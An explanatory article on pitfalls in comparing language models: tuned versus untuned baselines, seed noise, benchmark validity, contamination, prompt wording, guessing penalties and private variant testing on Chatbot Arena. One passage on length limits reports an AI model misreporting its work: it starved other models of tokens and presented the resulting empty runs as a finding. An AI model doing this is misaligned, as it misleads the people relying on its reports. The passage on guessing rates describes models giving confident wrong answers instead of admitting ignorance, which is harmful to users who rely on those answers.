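Some of the failures are also weak evidence against the original ideas. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for any particular change, because they wanted to rule out tuning as an explanation for the differences. They tested a simplified version of HyperConnections, whose developers had reported gains in much larger models. LayerScale, which lost 0.9 points, starts with each layer contributing almost nothing, and its developers had chosen their training settings to suit that. The study is fairly good evidence of how these changes perform when added to a standard recipe, but not of how well each could perform with a recipe tuned for it.

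### Optimisers that were twice as fast

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW has long been the usual one, and the developers of many newer optimisers have claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after training on D tokens, and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival:

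$$L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta, \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

If a new optimiser reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

Several of the earlier claims relied on a baseline that used the learning rate from GPT-3's training recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speed-up just because its developers had tuned it.

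To tune all the optimisers equally, Wen and colleagues varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. Using identical settings would have been unfair because the best values differ between optimisers. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

After this search, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speed-up fell to about 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with Muon, one of the best new optimisers, averaged 67.0% on ten tests, compared with 67.2% for one trained with AdamW. Muon and similar optimisers also need somewhat more computation per step (less than 10% if implemented efficiently), so a speed-up of 1.1 in tokens may save very little time.

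Even a careful team can end up with a weak baseline. The developers of the optimiser Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Earlier, *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reported that Adam, AdamW's predecessor, reached a loss of 1.277 with good settings, against 1.342 for LAMB, an optimiser that its developers had claimed was better than Adam.

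Poor tuning can also make a new method look worse than it is. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimisers stay about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping this speedup requires adjusting the learning rate and weight decay by particular rules as the model grows.

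Wen and colleagues couldn't run a full search for every optimiser at 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, poor tuning could account for part of the decline from 1.4 to 1.1. The two studies also used different training data, so we can't be sure that tuning explains their disagreement.

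### One baseline in five shapes

A small Transformer baseline matched on parameter count can still have a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, examined a claim about Atome-LM, a model small enough for a microcontroller. Atome-LM's weights are ternary, meaning each is zero, a fixed value, or the negative of that value. The model combines three ways of using earlier text, and a component called a router sets the mix for each token. Its developers had reported that a 60,000-parameter version had 22% lower perplexity than a Transformer of the same size with ordinary weights.

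Veldanda trained Atome's design and five Transformer shapes on 16 million bytes of children's stories, with three seeds each. The five shapes have the same number of parameters to within 3%. With ordinary weights for all models, Atome's design had a loss of 2.808. The last column converts the differences in loss to perplexity:

| Transformer layers | Width | Loss | Atome's perplexity is lower by |
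|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 2.835 | 3% |
| 2 | 36 | 3.080 | 24% |
| 3 | 32 | 3.239 | 35% |
| 4 | 28 | 3.411 | 45% |
| 6 | 24 | 3.477 | 49% |

Atome's lead over the one-layer Transformer is within the variation between random seeds, but its lead over the six-layer Transformer looks like a breakthrough. A paper with only one of these baselines could truthfully report either result, depending on which one it used.

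The best shape also depends on the amount of training. After training on 130 million bytes, the one-layer Transformer was the worst of the three shapes that Veldanda tested. Atome's design clearly beat all three, but a simpler recurrent model without a router did better still, with a loss of 1.516 to Atome's 1.668. The simpler model was 5.6% larger, which is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The advantage over Transformers at this budget therefore didn't require a router.

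Veldanda did not rerun the original experiment, which used far less text and repeated it about six times, so the 22% may have been correct under those conditions. All five shapes also shared one learning rate, and some might have done better with another. The learning rate changed the result of a separate test in the same study, in which Veldanda trained models with ordinary weights first and switched to ternary weights for the last tenth of training. These models did 15.3% worse than models with ternary weights throughout when the learning rate after the switch was typically low, but did better with a much higher one.

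### How much do identical runs differ?

Several of these teams measured seed noise by training the same design more than once:

| Researchers | Models | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | LSTMs on Penn Treebank | about 0.4 in perplexity |
| Narang and colleagues | 223 million parameters, early in training | about 0.005 in loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 23 billion tokens | 0.2 points in the average of 12 tests |
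| Veldanda | 60,000 parameters, 16 million bytes | 0.02 to 0.15 in loss, depending on the shape |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | swings of 2% to 4% in accuracy |

Melis and colleagues concluded that two of their models had to differ by 1.0 in perplexity before the difference was reliable. Fixing the random seed barely reduced the variation between training runs, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

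The noise in Zhao's results looks far smaller than in Allen-Zhu's, probably partly because Zhao's scores are averaged over 12 tests. Zhao and colleagues also retrained their baseline on a different brand of processor, with the same program and data. The average score changed by only 0.01 points, but the score rose by 2.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and fell by 2.1 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A paper that reported only BoolQ could have presented the change of processor as a solid improvement.

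These figures show roughly how many runs a comparison needs. If runs of the same design have a standard deviation of σ, and one design is truly better by δ, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level needs about

$$r = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each design. With σ = 0.2 points, three runs each are roughly enough to detect a gain of half a point. With σ = 1 point, a gain of one point takes 16 runs each. (The formula is slightly optimistic for very few runs.) Few teams can train a large model 32 times to test one idea.

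### When a real gain is invisible

In the smaller of two studies, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for university research. Scores differed by only 1% to 2% between designs, which is less than the swings between seeds. One of the ideas in the comparison was Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu had invented. A Canon layer gives each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If h_t is the list of numbers that represents token t, the layer computes

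$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

where the model learns the weights w₀ to w₃, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to a Transformer's parameters. At this scale, they brought ordinary Transformers no clear gain.

Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models on at least ten times as much text, many of them with more parameters. The table shows average scores on 13 tests for ordinary Transformers with Llama's design, with and without Canon layers:

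| Parameters | Tokens | Without Canon layers | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 |

Allen-Zhu did not repeat any run with a new seed, but every row included two runs of each design, at different learning rates. In all four rows, the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run. If the designs were equally good and the runs independent, the probability of this would be (1/6)⁴, or about 1 in 1,300. The gain therefore seems real, and the smaller study had failed to detect it. The larger runs used more and better training text, so we can't tell whether the quantity or the quality made the gain visible.

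NVIDIA had published a score for its own 8-billion-parameter Transformer, trained on the same data with the same number of tokens. On the ten tests both used, NVIDIA's model averaged 60.1, Allen-Zhu's plain Llama about 62.6, and the version with Canon layers about 63.6. Compared with NVIDIA's published score, Canon layers would have appeared to add 3.5 points instead of about 1. The other 2.5 points come from differences in tuning and implementation, and perhaps in the test program, since NVIDIA's model was not available for retesting. The same change can therefore appear to have no effect in a small experiment and about three times its real effect when the baseline is weaker.

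A baseline can also lack a lightweight component that would change the result. Allen-Zhu compared two linear models, GLA5 and GDN2. GLA5 adds new information to its fixed-size memory of the text, while GDN2 uses a more elaborate rule that also corrects what is already stored. Without Canon layers, GDN2 led by 0.4 to 1.1 points at every size. Adding Canon layers to both narrowed the gap to at most 0.3 points. Much of the elaborate rule's benefit on these tests may therefore come from making the last few tokens easier to use, which Canon layers do more simply.

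Allen-Zhu has a stake in the results, having invented the winning component and developed GLA5 and GDN2. The Canon version of Llama also handles word positions differently, so its gain can't be attributed to Canon alone. However, the plain Llama is a stronger baseline than NVIDIA's, the code and results are public, and some findings are unfavourable to Allen-Zhu's own linear models.

### Good scores that hide a weakness

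On the 13 standard tests, GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers scored slightly higher than the best Transformers of the same size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a much simpler task. Each input stated five people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, and the models had to give the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model got at least 99% right. With 500 tokens of extra text, the Transformers still got at least 99.5%, but the linear models ranged from 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model of any size reached only 73%.

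The average score on standard tests is a poor measure of how well a model finds details in a text it is given. Two 8-billion-parameter models, both with Canon layers, had similar averages on 13 tests, 67.9 for GDN2 and 67.1 for the Transformer. But with 2,000 tokens of extra text, GDN2 found the right birth year 68% of the time and the Transformer 98%. Standard tests mostly measure what a model learned in training, and linear models such as GDN2 store that knowledge well. A summariser instead has to find names and dates in an article it has never seen.

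Even a common retrieval test did not reveal the problem. The test hides one artificial sentence in a long text, such as a statement that a certain word's "special magic number" is 7392041. The linear models did very well on this test, but the artificial sentence stands out from its surroundings, unlike a birth year in a biography.

Loss can be misleading in a similar way. These are some of Zhao and colleagues' results at 1.2 billion parameters:

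| Design | Loss on held-out text | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention, which doesn't require the attention weights to add up to 1, raises perplexity only from 12.0 to 12.8, but its test average falls by 16 points, to about chance level. SSMax, which rescales the inputs to softmax, has a similar loss and scores 6 points below the baseline. A researcher who looked only at the loss would think both were slightly worse than the baseline and might try to improve them with more tuning.

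Zhao and colleagues suggest that models with Sigmoid Attention can't focus on a single earlier token. They point to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. They also report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. These figures can't all be right, because together they would lower the average by at most 11 points. The cause may also be their formula for Sigmoid Attention, which divides by the length of the text. That length was always 1,024 tokens in training, but test questions are usually much shorter, so the attention weights could be several times larger than in training. This would ruin the test scores without changing the loss, because the held-out texts also had 1,024 tokens.

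A small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in task performance. This effect is not new, and it can appear in writing as well as in multiple-choice tests. One change that Narang and colleagues tested, transparent attention, raised the loss only from 1.838 to 1.874, but after fine-tuning on XSum, the model's ROUGE-2 score was 10.4, against 17.8 for the ordinary Transformer.

A test can also be so hard that it doesn't show which design is better. Allen-Zhu gave models a text that stated one person's birth year and said that another person was born in the same year. The models had to give the second person's birth year without writing out their reasoning. There were three possible years, and nearly every model did about as well as guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the text was longer. Few teams can afford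 to compare designs at the size where this skill begins to appear.

Allen-Zhu addresses this by training models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that each require one skill, such as following a chain of links. A run costs a hundredth to a thousandth as much as a large one. In these small models, Canon layers had already helped Transformers and let the simpler linear design catch up. But Allen-Zhu designed the tasks and used them to develop Canon layers, so this is a limited test of the method. The method would be more convincing if the tasks also predicted how other researchers' designs perform at full size.

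## What makes a benchmark fair to the models tested on it?

A standard test can favour a design just by leaving out what that design does badly, as happened with Allen-Zhu's linear models. Benchmarks can also be unfair in other ways, and a fair one has to meet at least four conditions that people can check:

- The test measures what its makers say it measures.
- No model has seen the answers.
- Every model runs under suitable settings, and the results state them.
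- All developers have the same chances to submit models and withdraw them.

### What 445 benchmarks measure

Exam designers distinguish between reliability and validity. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, and a valid test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would agree on a pupil's score, but the score reflects only a small part of the pupil's writing ability. Similarly, a benchmark's scores can have small error bars even if the benchmark doesn't measure the intended ability.

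Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
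| Gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways.

The choice of items matters because they represent a much larger set of possible ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because students sit it without a calculator. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model would handle larger numbers. The CNN/DailyMail highlights were also convenient to collect, but many are poor references.

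Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but are less sure about using it to measure "logical reasoning", because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems.

The percentages in the table are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

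*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers can partly check validity from scores alone. Across models, scores on different maths benchmarks should rise and fall together, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If two maths tests had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with a test of story writing, that would be a good sign. If both also had a correlation of 0.9 with story writing, they might mostly measure something more general, such as how well a model follows instructions.

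### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like any average, it can hide differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

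Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, building an interactive data tool and planning a research project. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, with one attempt per task and no human help. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for a human employee that the work met.

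*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but when people graded their work, Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a human had submitted it. They suggest that benchmark scores can be misleading about work because many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models for particular benchmarks.

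The 17-point gap is limited evidence. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 17. The tasks also come from a single organisation.

The choice of work in a benchmark can change which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although it did badly at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the work where the best models matter most. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect the average office would need a different mix of work. A benchmark of "real work" therefore needs to define that term, just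 as a benchmark of "reasoning" does.

### Should a wrong guess cost anything?

The scoring rule is also part of what a benchmark measures. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that guesses can only gain, and one that admits it doesn't know gets nothing for its honesty. Suppose the benchmark instead subtracts λ points for each wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

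$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for no answer, the penalty for wrong answers determines when a model should answer. With no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

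Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In autumn 2026 this share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

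To see how the scoring rule can change a ranking, take two hypothetical models with the highest and lowest of these rates. The bold one answers 60% of all questions correctly and the cautious one 50%:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model (guesses on 59% of its failures) | 60% | 23.6% | 16.4% | 36.4 |
| Cautious model (guesses on 4% of its failures) | 50% | 2% | 48% | 48 |

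The bold model scores higher on accuracy, and the cautious one scores higher if each wrong answer loses a point. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.46 points. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer the bold model, while someone looking up the dose of a medicine should prefer the cautious one. The prompt should state the penalty, whatever it is, so that the model can take it into account.

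The guessing rate alone is not a good way to rank models either. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. A model with 90% accuracy and a rate of 59% gives 5.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than the 6.6 from a model with 40% accuracy and a rate of 11%.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, lets a model score well through memorization. If the training data is public, researchers can search it for long word sequences from the test. If it isn't, the benchmark's makers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the files, though a model that can't may still have trained on the questions from another source.

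Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and check whether scores drop. Bean and colleagues report a drop for GSM8K, which probably indicates contamination. However, it is difficult to make the new test exactly as hard as the old one.

A recent check by Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen at Epoch, which Mantell and Stewart describe, had this problem. Ou and Chen had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game about which people have been writing for nearly a decade. They then repeated the test with the sequel, which came out in 2026. These are the shares of games won at each game's hardest setting:

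| Player | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | 95% |

Astra did better at the sequel, which it knew less about, than at the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. People's odds of winning were 3.4 times as high in the sequel, which shows roughly how much easier it is, and Astra's were 2.6 times as high. Astra therefore gained slightly less than people did, as we would expect if its knowledge of the original had helped it somewhat, but the difference is too small and the human figures too rough to be sure that it did. Still, prior knowledge clearly doesn't explain most of Astra's success.

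Bean and colleagues note that when researchers spend years trying to improve on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it. The models' scores then rise faster than their ability, even if the test questions have been filtered out of the training data.

### Private tests

Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark keep at least some of its questions secret. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and mistakes are common. Oh cites a study that found systematic errors in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and showed that correcting them changed the ranking of models. The researchers could find those errors because MMLU is public.

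Epoch began publishing reviews of other people's benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It rated one of the eight benchmarks in the second batch as verified and three as flawed, and it didn't have enough information to decide on the other four.

A secret test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it and trusting the company not to keep them for training. The makers of a private test can reduce both problems by publishing a random sample of the questions, letting an independent reviewer see the rest, and releasing old questions as they replace them. The published sample also lets developers check whether their model fails because of the answer format.

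### A prompt that changes the ranking

The wording around a benchmark's questions affects a model's score, even when the questions are valid and unseen. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* that papers reported GSM8K scores up to 9 points apart for the same diffusion model, LLaDA, with the same decoding method and settings. LLaDA's slowest decoding method fills in one token per step, always the one the model is most confident about. Developers have proposed faster methods that fill in several tokens per step or reuse earlier calculations, and they often report no loss of accuracy.

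Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods against the slow one with several prompts. The table shows three of them, with the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

| Prompt | One token per step | Elastic-Cache | AdaBlock | Fast-dLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "Q" and "A" | 77.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| The same, plus "Let's think step by step" | 74.6 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 73.2 |
| Labels "Question" and "Answer" | 71.7 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
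| The same, plus three solved examples | 76.4 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| The same, plus five solved examples | 75.0 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 76.9 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 74.6 |

Writing out "Question" and "Answer" in full lowered the slow method's score by 5.6 points. The slow method, Elastic-Cache and AdaBlock each came first with two of the six prompts, so the developers of any of the three could have found a prompt with which their method came first. Across prompts, the rankings of all seven methods had an average Kendall's tau of 0.54, which means that, on average, two prompts put about 77% of pairs of methods in the same order.

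Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. Many of the methods score within a point of each other, and GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems, so they could swap places by luck. Zhang and colleagues resampled the problems and still found that rankings agreed poorly between prompts, but this doesn't rule out luck, because rankings of equally good methods would also disagree.

Their more convincing evidence comes from prompts that mean the same thing but produce very different scores. The fast method in this table fills in every token whose confidence exceeds 0.6:

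| Method | Steps | Prompt G | Prompt H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 128 | 68.2 | 78.5 |
| Several tokens per step | 25 to 28 | 62.5 | 74.0 |

With either prompt, the fast method is 4 to 6 points less accurate than the baseline. But if a paper copied the baseline's score from another paper that used prompt G, and ran the fast method with prompt H, it would report that the fast method was five times as fast and almost 6 points more accurate. Copying a baseline's score from another paper is therefore risky even when the model and the benchmark are the same.

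The wording of a prompt can also affect one type of model more than another. Zhang and colleagues tried eight prompts that differed only in single words or characters. The score of LLaDA, a diffusion model, varied by 1.1 points when it filled in one token per step and by 3.8 points when it filled in four. The score of Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model, varied by only 0.9 points. They conclude that diffusion models are more sensitive to wording, but Qwen3 solved about 92% of the problems, which leaves less room for variation. The evidence for greater sensitivity is good when LLaDA fills in four tokens per step but weak when it fills in one.

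### One prompt for all, or the best for each?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples in the prompt, which lets us compare the two obvious rules for choosing a prompt:

| Solved examples | One token per step | Elastic-Cache | Elastic-Cache's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.7 | 72.2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 76.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 76.4 | 76.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 76.7 | +1.2 |
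| Best for each | 76.7 | 76.7 | −0.1 |

If both methods get the same prompt, the result depends on which prompt it is. If each gets its best prompt, they tie.

Using the same prompt for every model, like using the same training settings, is simple but can favour one model, either by accident or because its developers trained it on similar prompts. Maynez and colleagues gave every model the plain instruction "Summarize the following article:" and picked the examples at random. The conditions still differed, because they used beam search for the encoder-decoder models and random sampling for most of the others.

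Testing each model with its best prompt gives a better idea of what it can do for someone willing to experiment. But this favors models whose testers tried more prompts, so researchers should try the same number for every model and choose the best one for each using separate practice questions before running the test.

For most comparisons, a good compromise is to run every model on the same varied set of prompts and report both the average and the range, as Zhang and colleagues also recommend. They found that leaving out any one of their eight prompts hardly changed the average ranking (a tau of 0.94), though this is a mild test because the other seven prompts remain.

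### Formats, tools and spending

A program usually has to find the model's answer before it can score it. If the program accepts only a number on the last line, "42 apples" may count as wrong. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems but follows the format only 85% of the time, and another solves 80% and follows it 99% of the time. If the two skills are independent, the first scores 76.5% and the second 79.2%, so the model that solves fewer problems ranks higher. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured formats. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

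Length limits cause similar problems. LLaDA's maximum answer length has to be set in advance. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, allowing more than 128 tokens made its answers worse, because it tended to skip the working and state a result, but a higher limit helped when the prompt did ask for reasoning. A low limit can also cut off models that reason at length. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

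Some top-scoring models also use a great deal of time and money. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports measurements by Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 had the top score on the firm's Intelligence Index, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as much text as the median model. The ranking might change if every model had a limit of ten minutes per task. A benchmark can set a common limit or let each developer choose, but either way readers need to see the time and money spent next to the score.

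When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored higher in less time, so no time limit between about 40 and 75 minutes would reverse the result.

Tools and supporting software can matter as much as time. OpenAI's launch chart for ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, showed Astra scoring 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software. The older models on the chart had run under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, but the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. For a safety comparison in the same announcement, OpenAI ran all the models with the same generic software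 and without the extra protections its customers get. This tests the models themselves better than the ARC-AGI-3 chart does, but is less representative of the products.

Even the hardware affects scores slightly. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on a different type of graphics card, scores changed by up to 1.1 points. With 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the two cards gave identical scores.

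### Twenty-seven tries on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The questions are always new, so nobody can memorise the answers. But developers could test several variants of an unreleased model there privately and publish only the best one's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

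Choosing the highest-rated of several privately tested variants inflates its rating even if all the variants are equally good, just as picking the best of several training runs does. If each rating has a standard error of 8 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will be rated about 2 standard errors, or 16 points, too high on average. A 16-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52.3%, but adjacent models at the top of a ranking are often closer than that. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. The part due to luck disappears if the operators discard the private votes and rate the released model on new ones. If they keep the old votes and add an equal number of new ones, half of that part remains.

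Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Developers can use such data to train models for the kind of question visitors ask. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions. A judge model decided those wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would have improved the model's win rate with human voters.

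The operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to submit more than another. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody can use. The first argument is weak if smaller developers don't know how many private tests are possible or can't afford to build 27 variants. The second is reasonable for users, who only need ratings of models they can choose. But knowing the number of private attempts would still help them judge the winner's score.

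Singh and colleagues proposed a public limit on the number of private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores after submission. The site's operators had promised stricter rules earlier in 2025, after Meta advertised the high rating of an experimental Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released. A limit on private testing would not have prevented this mismatch, so the site also has to check that the model people voted for is the one they can download.
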